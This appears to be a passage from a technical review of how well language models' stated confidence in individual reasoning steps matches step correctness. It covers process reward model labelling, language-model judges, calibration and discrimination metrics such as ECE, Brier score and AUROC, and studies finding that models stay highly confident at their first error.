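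Findings differ on how much the noise matters, partly because the studies tested different uses. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on their labels was better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among complete MATH solutions by LLaMA models. They suggest this is because PRM800K contains only GPT-4 solutions and their own dataset was four times larger. Zheng and colleagues found the reverse on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to locate errors. A reward model trained on PRM800K scored 56.5 out of 100 and Wang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd model scored 31.5, although the two had different base models.

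*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared three reward models trained on data from the same pool of 860,000 samples. The first used continuation labels, the second used labels from a language-model judge, and the third used only the roughly 40% of samples where both methods placed the error at the same step. The three models were about equally good at choosing the best complete solution. The third model was much better at locating errors than the first, and about as good as the second. Continuation labels can therefore be good enough for choosing solutions but too noisy for testing whether a model's confidence falls at the right step.

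*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports an error rate for step labels outside mathematics. Researchers corrected 46 of the 450 labels they reviewed by hand, or about 10%. They started from the existing labels rather than labelling the steps independently, which may have made them more inclined to agree.

### Correctness and usefulness

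A viable step doesn't necessarily help. Zhou, Cao and Ye (2026), in *From Correctness to Utility*, measure help directly, as the change in a model's chance of solving a problem when it starts from a given prefix. If q_s(x, p) is the success rate of model s on problem x after prefix p, and ∅ is an empty prefix, the gain is:

$$g_s(x, p) = q_s(x, p) - q_s(x, \varnothing)$$

If a model solves the Grace problem 60% of the time from scratch and still succeeds 60% of the time after `grace_weight = 125`, that line has zero gain, although it is correct. If the rate is 5% after line four, the gain there is −55 percentage points. A flawed prefix can in principle have positive gain, for instance if it contains a good plan and a mistake that most continuations correct.

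Zhou and colleagues estimated gain with six small models, including Qwen3-0.6B, Phi-4-mini and SmolLM3-3B, each of which completed every prefix eight times. On average, prefixes of solutions that reached the right answer became more useful as they got longer. Prefixes of solutions that reached a wrong answer had almost no effect early on and became harmful later. The six models agreed on these trends but agreed less on individual prefixes, especially when their abilities were very different. A hint that helps a weak model may add nothing for a strong one, so a grader's judgment of a step's usefulness can be right or wrong only for a particular model.

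One example concerns a woman with 100 teacups who has used three at each of 24 parties and needs four for each future party. An evaluator trained on gain chose a 195-token solution that calculates that 28 cups remain and divides by four to get 7. A process reward model chose a 478-token solution that reaches the same answer and then adds a correct but useless repetition of its conclusion.

As evidence that usefulness is a better target than correctness, the results are limited. In a search with 100 candidates, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved 78.0% of a set of 500 MATH problems with the gain-based evaluator and 69.2% with the process reward model. However, the process reward model had learned from Math-Shepherd labels, which also come from continuations, so the comparison doesn't involve human judgements of correctness. The subtraction in the formula also has little effect on training, because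 Zhou and colleagues train on pairs of prefixes from the same problem and the baseline cancels:

$$g_s(x, p_i) - g_s(x, p_j) = q_s(x, p_i) - q_s(x, p_j)$$

An evaluator trained to predict the value of the same prefixes reached 66.0%. The advantage over it therefore probably comes from other differences, such as the training on pairs or the group of six models. Usefulness may still be the better target for a search program. But a model that answers "Is this step correct?" with 99% is not wrong if the step is correct but useless.

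### Language-model judges

A strong language model with a reference solution can label thousands of steps without human effort or repeated completions. It can apply any of the three meanings of "correct" that the prompt specifies. Because it sees the reference solution, it judges each step with information the graded model never had. But it may reject a sound step because the step takes a different route from the reference, a bias Lightman and colleagues tried to avoid in their human labellers.

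Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its judgments with people's on a small sample. Theron's judge, Claude Opus 5.5 with a reference solution, accepted 97 of 100 error-free *ProcessBench* solutions and found the exact first error in 85 of 100 flawed ones. *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) reports over 96% accuracy for labels from GPT-5.

A weak judge can have a high overall agreement rate. If 95% of the steps are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time and finds no errors. Agreement also varies with the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), a study of question answering with a search tool, people agreed with the labels of the judge, QwQ-32B, on 84% of the steps in 50 traces. A second audit, with a frontier model, reported agreement as kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa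 was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning. The criterion for reasoning steps was whether they added "new useful information", which the researchers call inherently subjective. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the audit, but they are the steps for which stated confidence most needs a reliable label.

### Planted errors and proof checkers

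Researchers who insert an error into a correct solution know exactly where it is. MathCheck-GSM, which Zheng and colleagues compare with their own benchmark, has 516 test cases built from GSM8K problems, with synthetic step labels. A researcher could, for example, change 498 to 510 in the correct program for Grace and Alex. The label would be certain, but models may rarely make that kind of mistake. It is harder to invent a misreading such as the added 2, which a model actually made.

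Proof checkers remove human judgement from the check itself. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs, and uses Lean's response to label the step. The translation is the weak point. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean version refers to this fact in a form that the installed library does not accept. Lean therefore rejects the line, and the correct step gets the label "theorem misapplication".

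A proof checker also applies a stricter standard than most people do. The *LeanPRM* labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while *ProcessBench* counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. Three successive versions of a 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on the *LeanPRM* labels flagged a step before the reference error in 158, 236 and then 379 *ProcessBench* solutions. The researchers think the difference in standards explains most of this but have not tested it directly. If they are right, many of the verifier's apparent mistakes come from its stricter definition of a correct step.

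### Why the steps must be the model's own

None of these datasets can by itself show whether a model is well calibrated about its own reasoning. When Phi-4 grades a PRM800K step, it grades the work of a model fine-tuned from GPT-4, so the result measures how well Phi-4 verifies another model's solutions. A model that would never add the 2 to Alex's weight can easily reject line four, but that doesn't show how well it would grade the misreadings it does make.

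Even a model's own solutions can be unsuitable if someone else selected them. *ProcessBench* includes 351 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so that model could grade its own steps there. But Zheng and colleagues balanced right and wrong final answers within each set of problems, so the share of correct steps differs from the model's normal share. Researchers could still use such a sample to check whether wrong steps get lower grades than right ones, but not whether steps graded "95%" are correct 95% of the time in ordinary use. To check that, they have to draw fresh solutions from the model, collect its grades and then label those same steps. Every new model therefore needs thousands of new labels, which is the main reason such studies rely on language-model judges.

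### How label errors distort calibration

Suppose a judge wrongly flags a share f of the good steps and misses a share m of the bad ones. If the true share of correct steps is a, the share that the judge reports as correct is:

$$a_{\text{measured}} = a(1-f) + (1-a)m$$

Suppose the judge rejects f = 3% of correct steps and accepts m = 15% of incorrect ones. In a set of steps where 98% are correct, it accepts 0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.15 = 95.4%. A calibrated model that assigns these steps 98% confidence therefore looks overconfident by 2.6 points. The size and direction of this distortion depend on the share of steps that are actually correct.

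| True share correct | Measured share correct | A perfectly calibrated model appears |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 95.4% | Overconfident by 2.6 points |
| 90% | 88.8% | Overconfident by 1.2 points |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | Calibrated |
| 70% | 72.4% | Underconfident by 2.4 points |
| 50% | 56.0% | Underconfident by 6.0 points |

False alarms and missed errors cancel when a = m / (f + m), which is 83.3% here. Above that, there are so many correct steps that even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than missed errors. Most steps that models write are correct and most stated confidences are high, so false alarms usually matter more than missed errors.

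Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true share of correct steps, a = (a_measured − m) / (1 − f − m), but only if they know both error rates well. Three false alarms among 100 good steps are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 1% to 8.5%. Over that range, a set of steps that is 98% correct would measure as 97.3% down to 90.0% correct.

Theron's figures of 97% and 85% are rates per solution, not per step. If a judge wrongly flags 3% of sound five-step solutions, and each step is equally likely to cause the false alarm, the false-alarm rate per step is only about 0.6%. If the judge still misses 15% of errors and 98% of steps are correct, it will mark 97.7% as correct, so most of the distortion disappears.

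Label errors do more damage to tests of whether a model gives its wrong steps lower grades. Suppose 98% of steps are correct, and the judge flags 3% of the correct steps (f) and misses 15% of the wrong ones (m). Then 2.94% of all steps are correct but flagged, and 1.70% are wrong and flagged, so about 63% of the flagged steps are correct. If the grades would have an AUROC of 0.90 with perfect labels, and the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the grades, the measured AUROC is only about 0.65, because most of the test's comparisons are between two correct steps.

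## Calibration, discrimination and combining step grades

Once researchers have grades and labels for the same steps, they can measure calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is how reliably the grades rank correct steps above wrong ones.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state perfect calibration as a formula. If p is the stated confidence in a step and y is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, the condition is:

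$$P(y = 1 \mid p = q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

No finite sample contains enough steps at every possible confidence to test this directly. Researchers therefore sort the steps into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its steps that are correct. The table shows this comparison for 100 invented steps, 80 of them correct.

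| Stated confidence | Steps | Correct steps | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 70 | 63 | 90% | 5 points |
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 10 points |
| 50% | 10 | 3 | 30% | 20 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share correct against stated confidence. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it, as all three points would in this example. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions are in each bin, so readers would not see that the largest gap here comes from only ten steps.

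Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by bin size. For n steps in bins B₁ to B_M, where acc is the share correct and conf is the average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here it is 0.7 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 7.5 points. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also give the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 20 points here.

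ECE depends on the choice of bins, because opposite errors in one bin cancel. Suppose a bin from 90% to 100% holds 50 steps graded 91%, all correct, and 50 steps graded 99%, of which 45 are correct. The average confidence and the share correct are both 95%, so the bin has no gap, even though each group of 50 is off by 9 points. This is easy to avoid when a model writes only a few different numbers, since each number can have its own bin.

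The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, the same score that Lin and colleagues used for GPT-3:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A correct step graded 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The 100 steps in the table have a Brier score of 0.134. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports the Brier score alongside ECE to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of measure.

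The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination. If all the steps in a bin have the same confidence, and a is the overall share of correct steps, it splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \tfrac{|B_m|}{n}(\text{acc}_m - a)^2}_{\text{separation}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{base rate}}$$

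For the table, these are 0.008, 0.034 and 0.160. The third depends only on the share of correct steps, so Brier scores are not comparable across datasets with different shares.

### Measuring discrimination

AUROC, the chance that a correct step gets a higher grade than a wrong one, comes from comparing every pair of n₊ correct and n₋ wrong steps:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbb{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[p_i = p_j]\Bigr)$$

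The 80 correct and 20 wrong steps in the table form 1,600 pairs. The correct step has the higher grade in 917 of them, and 546 are ties, each counted as half, so the AUROC is (917 + 273) / 1,600 = 0.74.

The next table compares these grades with three simpler ways of grading 80 correct and 20 wrong steps.

| Grades | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 80% | 0 points | 0.160 | 0.50 |
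| Always 95% | 15 points | 0.183 | 0.50 |
| The grades above | 7.5 points | 0.134 | 0.74 |
| 40% for every correct step, 30% for every wrong one | 54 points | 0.306 | 1.00 |

The grades that are always 80% have the lowest calibration error but an AUROC no better than chance, while the grades with the highest calibration error have a perfect AUROC.

Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. Histogram binning, one repair that Guo and colleagues review, replaces each grade with the share of correct predictions at that grade in a separate labelled sample. It would turn 40% into 100% and 30% into 0%, which makes the grades perfect. It would also turn "always 95%" into "always 80%", which removes the calibration error but leaves the AUROC at 0.5. The correction depends on the labelled sample resembling the steps the model will grade.

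In practice, scoring methods with similar discrimination can also differ in calibration. Mavi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3.2-11B to score GSM8K solutions written by another fine-tuned copy of that model. Scoring whole solutions and separate steps gave nearly the same AUROC for the final answer, 0.869 and 0.872, but the calibration error was 7.5 points for whole solutions and 14.4 points for separate steps.

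### Base rates, related steps and position

Most steps are correct, so uniformly high confidence can look well calibrated. A constant grade of 99% looks almost calibrated on easy problems but is far too high on hard ones. Calibration results should therefore include the share of correct steps and a comparison with a constant grade equal to that share.

AUROC does not have this problem, but it can make a grader look more useful than it is when errors are rare. A grader that only flags steps or leaves them unflagged, and that flags 90% of wrong steps and 10% of correct ones, has an AUROC of 0.90. If 98% of steps are correct, it flags an average of 1.8 wrong steps and 9.8 correct ones per 100, so only about 16% of its flags are right.

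Steps from the same problem are also not independent evidence. One misreading can cause errors in several steps, and a hard problem can cause errors in several solutions. Mavi and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on CoQA, a set of conversations averaging 13.5 questions, and it answered 81.2% of the questions correctly. If its errors were independent, about 6% of conversations of average length would have no errors. The actual figure was 16.1%, which suggests that errors cluster in some conversations, though variation in conversation length also raises the figure.

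This bunching makes ordinary confidence intervals too narrow. For example, if 90% of 1,000 steps are correct, with ten steps from each of 100 problems, treating the steps as independent gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points. If the outcomes of two steps from the same problem have a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 steps carry only as much information as about 270 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 3.6 points.

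The usual remedy is a clustered bootstrap. A program draws problems at random with replacement, keeps all the steps of each problem it draws, and recalculates the measure. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Grouping results by problem can change a conclusion. When Theron tested whether Qwen2.5-7B's confidence fell more at an error than at a matching sound step, treating each solution as independent gave a p-value of 0.012. Averaging the results for each problem first raised it to 0.059, above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

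A grader can also appear to detect errors just by lowering its confidence at each step. Suppose a model writes ten solutions of five steps each. Five are sound, and the other five have their first errors at different steps, one each at steps one to five. If every step from the first error onwards counts as wrong, one solution is wrong at step one, two are wrong at step two, and so on up to five at step five. A grader that gives the five steps of every solution 99%, 98%, 97%, 96% and 95%, without reading them, has an AUROC of 0.69. In Theron's data from four models, step number alone gave AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.74.

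To remove this effect, Theron calculates AUROC separately for the steps at each position k and averages the results, weighted by the number of steps n_k:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} = \frac{\sum_k n_k\,\text{AUROC}_k}{\sum_k n_k}$$

The grader that counts down from 99% gives every step at a given position the same grade, so its AUROC falls to 0.5 when computed separately at each position. Positions where all the steps have the same label have no AUROC and drop out. This correction does not remove differences between problems, so comparing steps within the same problem is a stricter test.

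Changing the labels can also remove the effect. If only the first error in each of the ten solutions counts as wrong, there is one wrong step at each position, and position alone scores 0.5. The labels should match what the grade is meant to measure. Marking every step after the first error as wrong suits trajectory confidence but not step confidence.

### How the grades of separate steps combine

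Multiplying conditional confidences gives the chance that a whole trace is free of errors. With V_t again standing for "step t is correct", this is the chain rule of probability:

$$P(V_1, \ldots, V_n) = P(V_1)\,P(V_2 \mid V_1)\cdots P(V_n \mid V_1, \ldots, V_{n-1})$$

If a model gives each of five steps a 95% chance of being correct, assuming the earlier steps are correct, then the chance that all five are correct is 0.95⁵ = 77%. The errors don't have to be independent, because each grade already takes the earlier steps into account. However, the model must base all the grades on the same text, and a grade written during solving is based only on the text written so far.

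A marginal confidence is the chance that a step is correct with no assumption about the others. Marginal confidences don't determine the chance that all steps are correct, but they limit it. Write c_t for the confidence in step t and 1 − c_t for the doubt about it. The chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, because adding them counts every possible error at least once. The chance that all steps are correct also cannot exceed the chance that any particular one is. Together these give:

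$$\max\Bigl(0,\; 1 - \sum_{t=1}^{n}(1 - c_t)\Bigr) \;\le\; P(V_1, \ldots, V_n) \;\le\; \min_t c_t$$

If five steps each have a 95% chance of being correct, their error probabilities add up to 25%, so the chance that all five are correct lies between 75% and 95%. Both limits are possible. In 100 such traces with five errors at each step, 75 traces are sound if every error falls in a different trace, and 95 are sound if the same five traces contain all the errors. If errors are independent, the chance is 77%, close to the lower limit.

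Adams and Levine apply the same reasoning to deductive arguments, where the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. They connect this with the lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, yet the statement that every ticket will lose is certainly false. The 1,000 uncertainties of 0.1% add up to 100%, so the lower limit on the probability of that statement is zero.

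Whether a model's numbers are inconsistent therefore depends on the prompt. In Theron's prompt, the grade is the confidence that a step is correct "taken on its own", which is closer to a marginal grade than a conditional one. If a model gives 95% for each of five steps and 95% for the trajectory, its numbers break the product rule but stay within the limits. As marginal grades, they are consistent only if the model's errors always occur together, which is unlikely in long solutions. A trajectory confidence above the lowest marginal step confidence is inconsistent under any assumption.

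### Product, minimum and mean as scores for a trace

A program that compares whole traces needs one score for each. The table applies three common choices to invented step grades.

| Step grades | Product | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 95% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| Four steps at 99%, one at 80% | 77% | 80% | 95% |
| Five steps at 85% | 44% | 85% | 85% |
| Twenty steps at 98% | 67% | 98% | 98% |
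| The faulty program for Grace and Alex | 3% | 5% | 71% |

Of the three, only the product estimates the chance that a trace has no errors, provided the grades are conditional and calibrated. It is misleading when traces differ in how finely they divide the work. A solution in twenty small steps can score below one in five large steps only because its product includes more grades, each slightly below 1.

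The minimum identifies the weakest step but doesn't reflect how many other steps are doubtful. It ranks five steps at 85% above a trace with a single step at 80%, although the second trace is much more likely to be free of errors. The mean can hide a fatal error among sound steps, as it does for the faulty program. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n grades, removes the product's penalty for length and is more sensitive to a low grade than the mean. In *Grounding the Score* (2026), a study of reward models for problems with images, the geometric mean gave the best or nearly the best results for choosing among eight solutions.

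In practice, the difference between taking the product and the minimum of step scores can be small. Lightman and colleagues used their GPT-4-based reward model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. The product selected a correct solution for 78.2% of problems and the minimum for 77.6%, a difference of three problems. When they counted neutral steps as wrong, the minimum did slightly better, at 77.8% to 77.4%.

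The choice of how to combine step scores matters more if the scores estimate future success rather than correctness. Suppose the chance of reaching the right answer is 60% after each of the first four steps and 100% after the last. The product is 13% because it counts the same uncertainty four times, while the last score correctly gives 100%. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* confirms this pattern on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The last score worked best for reward models trained on sampled continuations, and the product and minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a language-model judge.

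Three other studies of reward models also suggest that the best way to combine step grades depends on the labels used in training. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that the last score worked best for a verifier trained on the success rates of continuations. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) found that the last score worked poorly for models trained on human step labels and much better for models trained on labels derived from outcomes. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) found that, with outcome-derived labels, the product and minimum did worse than methods that give more weight to high grades, including the maximum. All three studies used trained verifiers. For verbalized confidence, the prompt would have to establish whether a number means "this step is correct" or "this solution will succeed".

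The best way to combine scores can also vary with the task. *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024) scored possible actions by their token probabilities. On a simulated shopping site, CodeLlama-34B succeeded in 33% of tasks using the minimum probability and 30% using the mean. On shell commands, the same model reached 18% with the minimum and 24% with the mean. These figures come from a single run, so the three-point difference on the shopping site is weak evidence.

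### When ranking is enough

Choosing the best of several complete solutions requires only a good ranking, even if the scores are badly calibrated. The relevant test is how well the scores discriminate among solutions to the same problem, since the program never chooses between solutions to different problems.

Step grades can rank the steps correctly and still rank the traces incorrectly when combined. Suppose one trace has steps graded 99% and 80%, and another has two steps graded 90%. Their products are 79% and 81%, so the second trace ranks higher. If the model had written 85% instead of 90%, the order of the three grades would be the same, but the second trace's product would be 72% and it would rank lower. Taking the minimum ranks the second trace higher in both cases. The result of multiplying or averaging step grades therefore depends on their levels as well as their order.

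Grades must be calibrated if they are compared with a fixed threshold to decide whether to stop, continue or ask for help. Guo and colleagues describe an automated diagnosis system that hands over to a doctor when its confidence is low. Suppose checking a step costs $1 and an undetected error costs $20. A check is worthwhile when the probability of an error is greater than 1/20, so steps graded below 95% should be checked. A model that writes 97% for steps that are correct only 90% of the time will skip the check, losing an average of $2 per step to save $1. Lightman and colleagues needed only a ranking to select solutions, but they needed a threshold when they used their reward model to label steps for smaller models. Because the reward model slightly favoured positive labels, they counted a step as wrong if it gave the negative label a probability above 20%.

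If a flag makes the model reconsider a step, the threshold also has to allow for the harm done to correct steps. Let π be the share of flags that fall on wrong steps, G the gain in solved problems, in percentage points, from flagging a wrong step, and L the loss from flagging a correct one. Theron shows that flagging helps on average only if:

$$\pi > \frac{L}{G + L}$$

For Llama-3.1-8B, Theron measured a gain of 10.2 points and a loss of 13.0 points from inserting a confidence of 10% instead of 95%, so at least 56% of the flags would have to be right for the gains to offset the losses. When 98% of steps are correct, only 16% of the flags from the detector described above, which has an AUROC of 0.90, are right. False alarms also add up over a solution. With a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, five correct steps have only a 77% chance of passing without a flag.

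## How well stated step confidence matches step correctness

Most direct tests find that models state high confidence in their steps whether the steps are right or wrong. Theron traces this finding to *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* by Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), which reported extreme overconfidence and poor calibration in multi-step mathematics. Later studies compare stated confidence with labels marking whether each step is correct, which shows whether confidence falls where the reasoning goes wrong.

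### Picking out faulty solutions

Mavi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B on GSM8K and CoQA and had it state its confidence at the end of each step. On GSM8K, the model writes a formula at each step, sends it to a calculator program and continues with the result. On CoQA, each step answers one question in a conversation about a text, so it is more like a short answer than a reasoning step. The researchers flagged a whole solution if any of its steps looked doubtful, and compared the model's own confidence with several other scorers.

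| Source of the step scores | AUROC, GSM8K | AUROC, CoQA | Share of right answers with faulty steps flagged, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model's stated confidence | 0.546 | 0.624 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-11B without the fine-tuning, as a separate grader | 0.676 | 0.613 | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini as a separate grader | 0.670 | 0.665 | 30% |
| A scorer trained on the model's internal activations | 0.750 | 0.919 | 27% |
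| Llama-3.2-11B trained to output a score | 0.907 | 0.952 | 60% |

On GSM8K, the model's stated step confidences were barely better than chance at distinguishing faulty solutions from correct ones. No threshold identified more than 10% of the faulty solutions unless it flagged every solution, so at least 90% of the faulty solutions must have had the highest confidence score. A single confidence score for the whole solution did no better, with an AUROC of 0.556.

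The paper concludes that self-evaluating systems give meaningful confidence estimates, but its evidence comes largely from trained or separate scorers. The best scorer started from the same base model, but the researchers replaced its text output with a numerical score and trained it on labelled solutions, which makes it an external verifier. Even this scorer wrongly flagged 31% of sound solutions on GSM8K and 17% on CoQA at the threshold where it caught 90% of faulty ones.

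In 60 of 879 GSM8K test cases, the model reached the right answer through faulty steps. In one problem about the sum of two people's ages, the model assumed that they were 5 and 15, which was not in the question, and still got the right total. Stated step confidence flagged none of these 60 cases, while the trained scorer flagged 36. These figures do not include false alarms.

The comparison may somewhat understate how well stated confidence can work. The fine-tuning taught the model to solve the tasks, not to grade its steps, and may have made it worse at grading. The version without this training graded better on GSM8K, but it also did its grading in a separate pass, so either difference could explain the result.

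### Confidence at the first error

Theron examined what happens at the faulty step, which a score for a whole solution doesn't show. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4 together made 15,200 attempts at GSM8K and MATH problems. After every step, the models wrote their step confidence and trajectory confidence (labelled "On-track" in the prompt).

Theron kept 3,873 attempts that followed the required format and came from problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The judge, Claude Opus 5.5, read the steps without their percentages. It found an error in 2,017 attempts and none in 1,821. Theron excluded the remaining 35, mostly because the answer was wrong but the judge had found no faulty step. Theron also checked the judge by reading 30 wrong solutions by Qwen and Llama without seeing the judge's labels, and placed the first error at the same step in 28 of them.

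| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step confidence at the first error | 95.3% | 97.6% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Trajectory confidence at the first error | 95.1% | 97.2% | 99.2% | 99.9% |
| Average trajectory confidence in error-free solutions | 95.5% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Errors with a drop of at least 10 points | 1.6% | 8.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Matching sound steps with such a drop | 1.4% | 4.1% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
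| AUROC at the same position, trajectory confidence | 0.537 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.500 |
| AUROC at the same position, step confidence | 0.536 | 0.552 | 0.522 | 0.500 |

Confidence at the first error was almost the same as in error-free solutions. Theron compared each error with the same step number in an error-free solution to the same problem, and only Llama showed a clear difference. Llama's trajectory confidence fell 1.2 points more at the error, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.9. This effect is probably real but far too small to identify errors in practice.

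The AUROCs in the table compare steps at the same position. When steps were compared regardless of position, trajectory confidence scored between 0.50 and 0.60, below the 0.69 to 0.74 for step number alone. All these figures count every step from the first error onwards as wrong, which is too strict for step confidence. The comparison at the first error avoids this problem, and step confidence was just as high there.

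Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain the result. If the judge had often placed the error one step too early or too late, a drop in confidence might appear next to the step it marked. In Llama's solutions, however, average trajectory confidence was 97.9% one step before the marked error, 97.2% at the error and 97.2% one step after. Confidence was similarly flat for the other three models.

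#### Whether the numbers are calibrated

Low discrimination does not by itself mean poor calibration, and Theron does not report the share of all steps that were correct. The counts still allow a rough check of trajectory confidence, which by the last step should match the share of solutions without errors. In the sample, 58% of Qwen's solutions were error-free, as were 47% of Llama's, 36% of Mistral's and 60% of Phi-4's. If trajectory confidence stayed near the levels in the table until the end, it was too high by roughly 35 to 65 points.

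This gap is partly due to the choice of problems. Theron left out problems that a model almost always solved, which are the ones where high confidence is justified. Phi-4 solved so many of the 400 problems it attempted that only 25 remained in its sample. Its stated confidence, almost always 100%, would look much better calibrated across all 400, but it would be no more useful for identifying errors.

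The models' trajectory confidence also failed to reflect the combined uncertainty of the steps in a solution. At the first error, Qwen's trajectory confidence averaged 9.2 points higher than the product of its step confidences so far. Trajectory confidence did not have to match that product exactly, since the prompt asked about each step on its own. But in all four models, it was within half a point of the current step's confidence, so the models may have just repeated that number.

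Theron also tested whether confidence recovers unusually fast when it does fall at an error, which would hide the warning from anyone reading later steps. The test covered only 117 drops, 88 of them in Llama's solutions. Confidence recovered no faster after a drop at an error than after a drop in an error-free solution.

#### Possible explanations

Theron considers three explanations for the missing drops in confidence. Once a model has written a step, it may tend to produce text that treats the step as correct. Models of this size may also be unable to check difficult steps. Finally, a model may have an internal signal of uncertainty that does not affect the percentage it writes.

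Phi-4 is much better at mathematics than the three smaller models but no better at detecting its errors, which is some evidence that the failure to detect errors is not simply due to a lack of ability. The experiment can't settle this, because the models never graded their finished steps in a fresh prompt, and Theron did not compare the stated percentages with token probabilities. The paper is also a single-author preprint that covers one prompt format and no models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 or DeepSeek-R1.

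### Confidence in recalled facts

Stated confidence seems more informative when a step consists of recalling a fact. *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a model was asked whether Quentin Tarantino or Akira Kurosawa won an Academy Award first. The model correctly chose Kurosawa but dated his first award to 1980 instead of 1951.

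To find such cases, Ishii and colleagues had models write each supporting fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object. The models gave a confidence from 0 to 1 after each triplet and another after the answer. The main test used 1,000 Japanese questions that each require two or three facts. GPT-4.1 labeled the triplets by comparing them with reference facts, and its labels agreed with a person's in 93% to 95% of the cases the researchers checked.

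The researchers also measured confidence in each triplet by sampling ten responses to the question and calculating the share that contained that triplet. The table compares the two methods. Its last two columns show how well the lowest triplet confidence separates correct answers with sound evidence from correct answers whose evidence contains a factual error.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, sampled | AUROC for flawed evidence, stated | AUROC for flawed evidence, sampled |
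|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.2 points | 9.6 points | 0.723 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.7 points | 17.2 points | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 31.6 points | 19.0 points | 0.679 | 0.693 |
| Phi-4 | 50.8 points | 10.7 points | 0.622 | 0.839 |

The paper's most prominent result is an AUROC of 0.84 for Phi-4 with sampling, compared with only 0.62 with stated confidence. For the other three models, the two methods separated sound from flawed evidence almost equally well on the Japanese questions, even though stated confidence was much worse calibrated. The methods can select different answers, so they did not grade exactly the same set. On 300 English questions, GPT-4.1 reached 0.82 with sampling and 0.69 with stated confidence.

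Theron's experiment also tested Phi-4, whose stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. The higher figure here suggests that the same model can express some doubt about facts but not about steps in a calculation. But the two measures differ, and the 0.62 is for choosing among complete answers. Phi-4 was severely overconfident in both studies. Only 46% of its triplets were correct, so if its stated confidence was too high at every level, a calibration error of 50.8 points means that it averaged about 97%.

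The results for Phi-4 fit the idea that a model's uncertainty may not affect the confidence it states. When Phi-4 was uncertain about a fact, its samples differed, but its stated confidence stayed high. Rescaling the stated confidence with labelled data only partly reduced the calibration error, from 29.7 to 12.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini and from 50.8 to 32.6 points for Phi-4.

Sampling fails when a model repeats the same mistake. Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong triplets that appeared in all ten samples, 30 each from GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. In 49% of them, the model had given a number or date close to the right one, such as 1873 instead of 1871. In another 38%, it had confused people, companies or places that had similar names or were of the same kind. If a model adds the 2 to Alex's weight in every sample, sampling will give that step full confidence.

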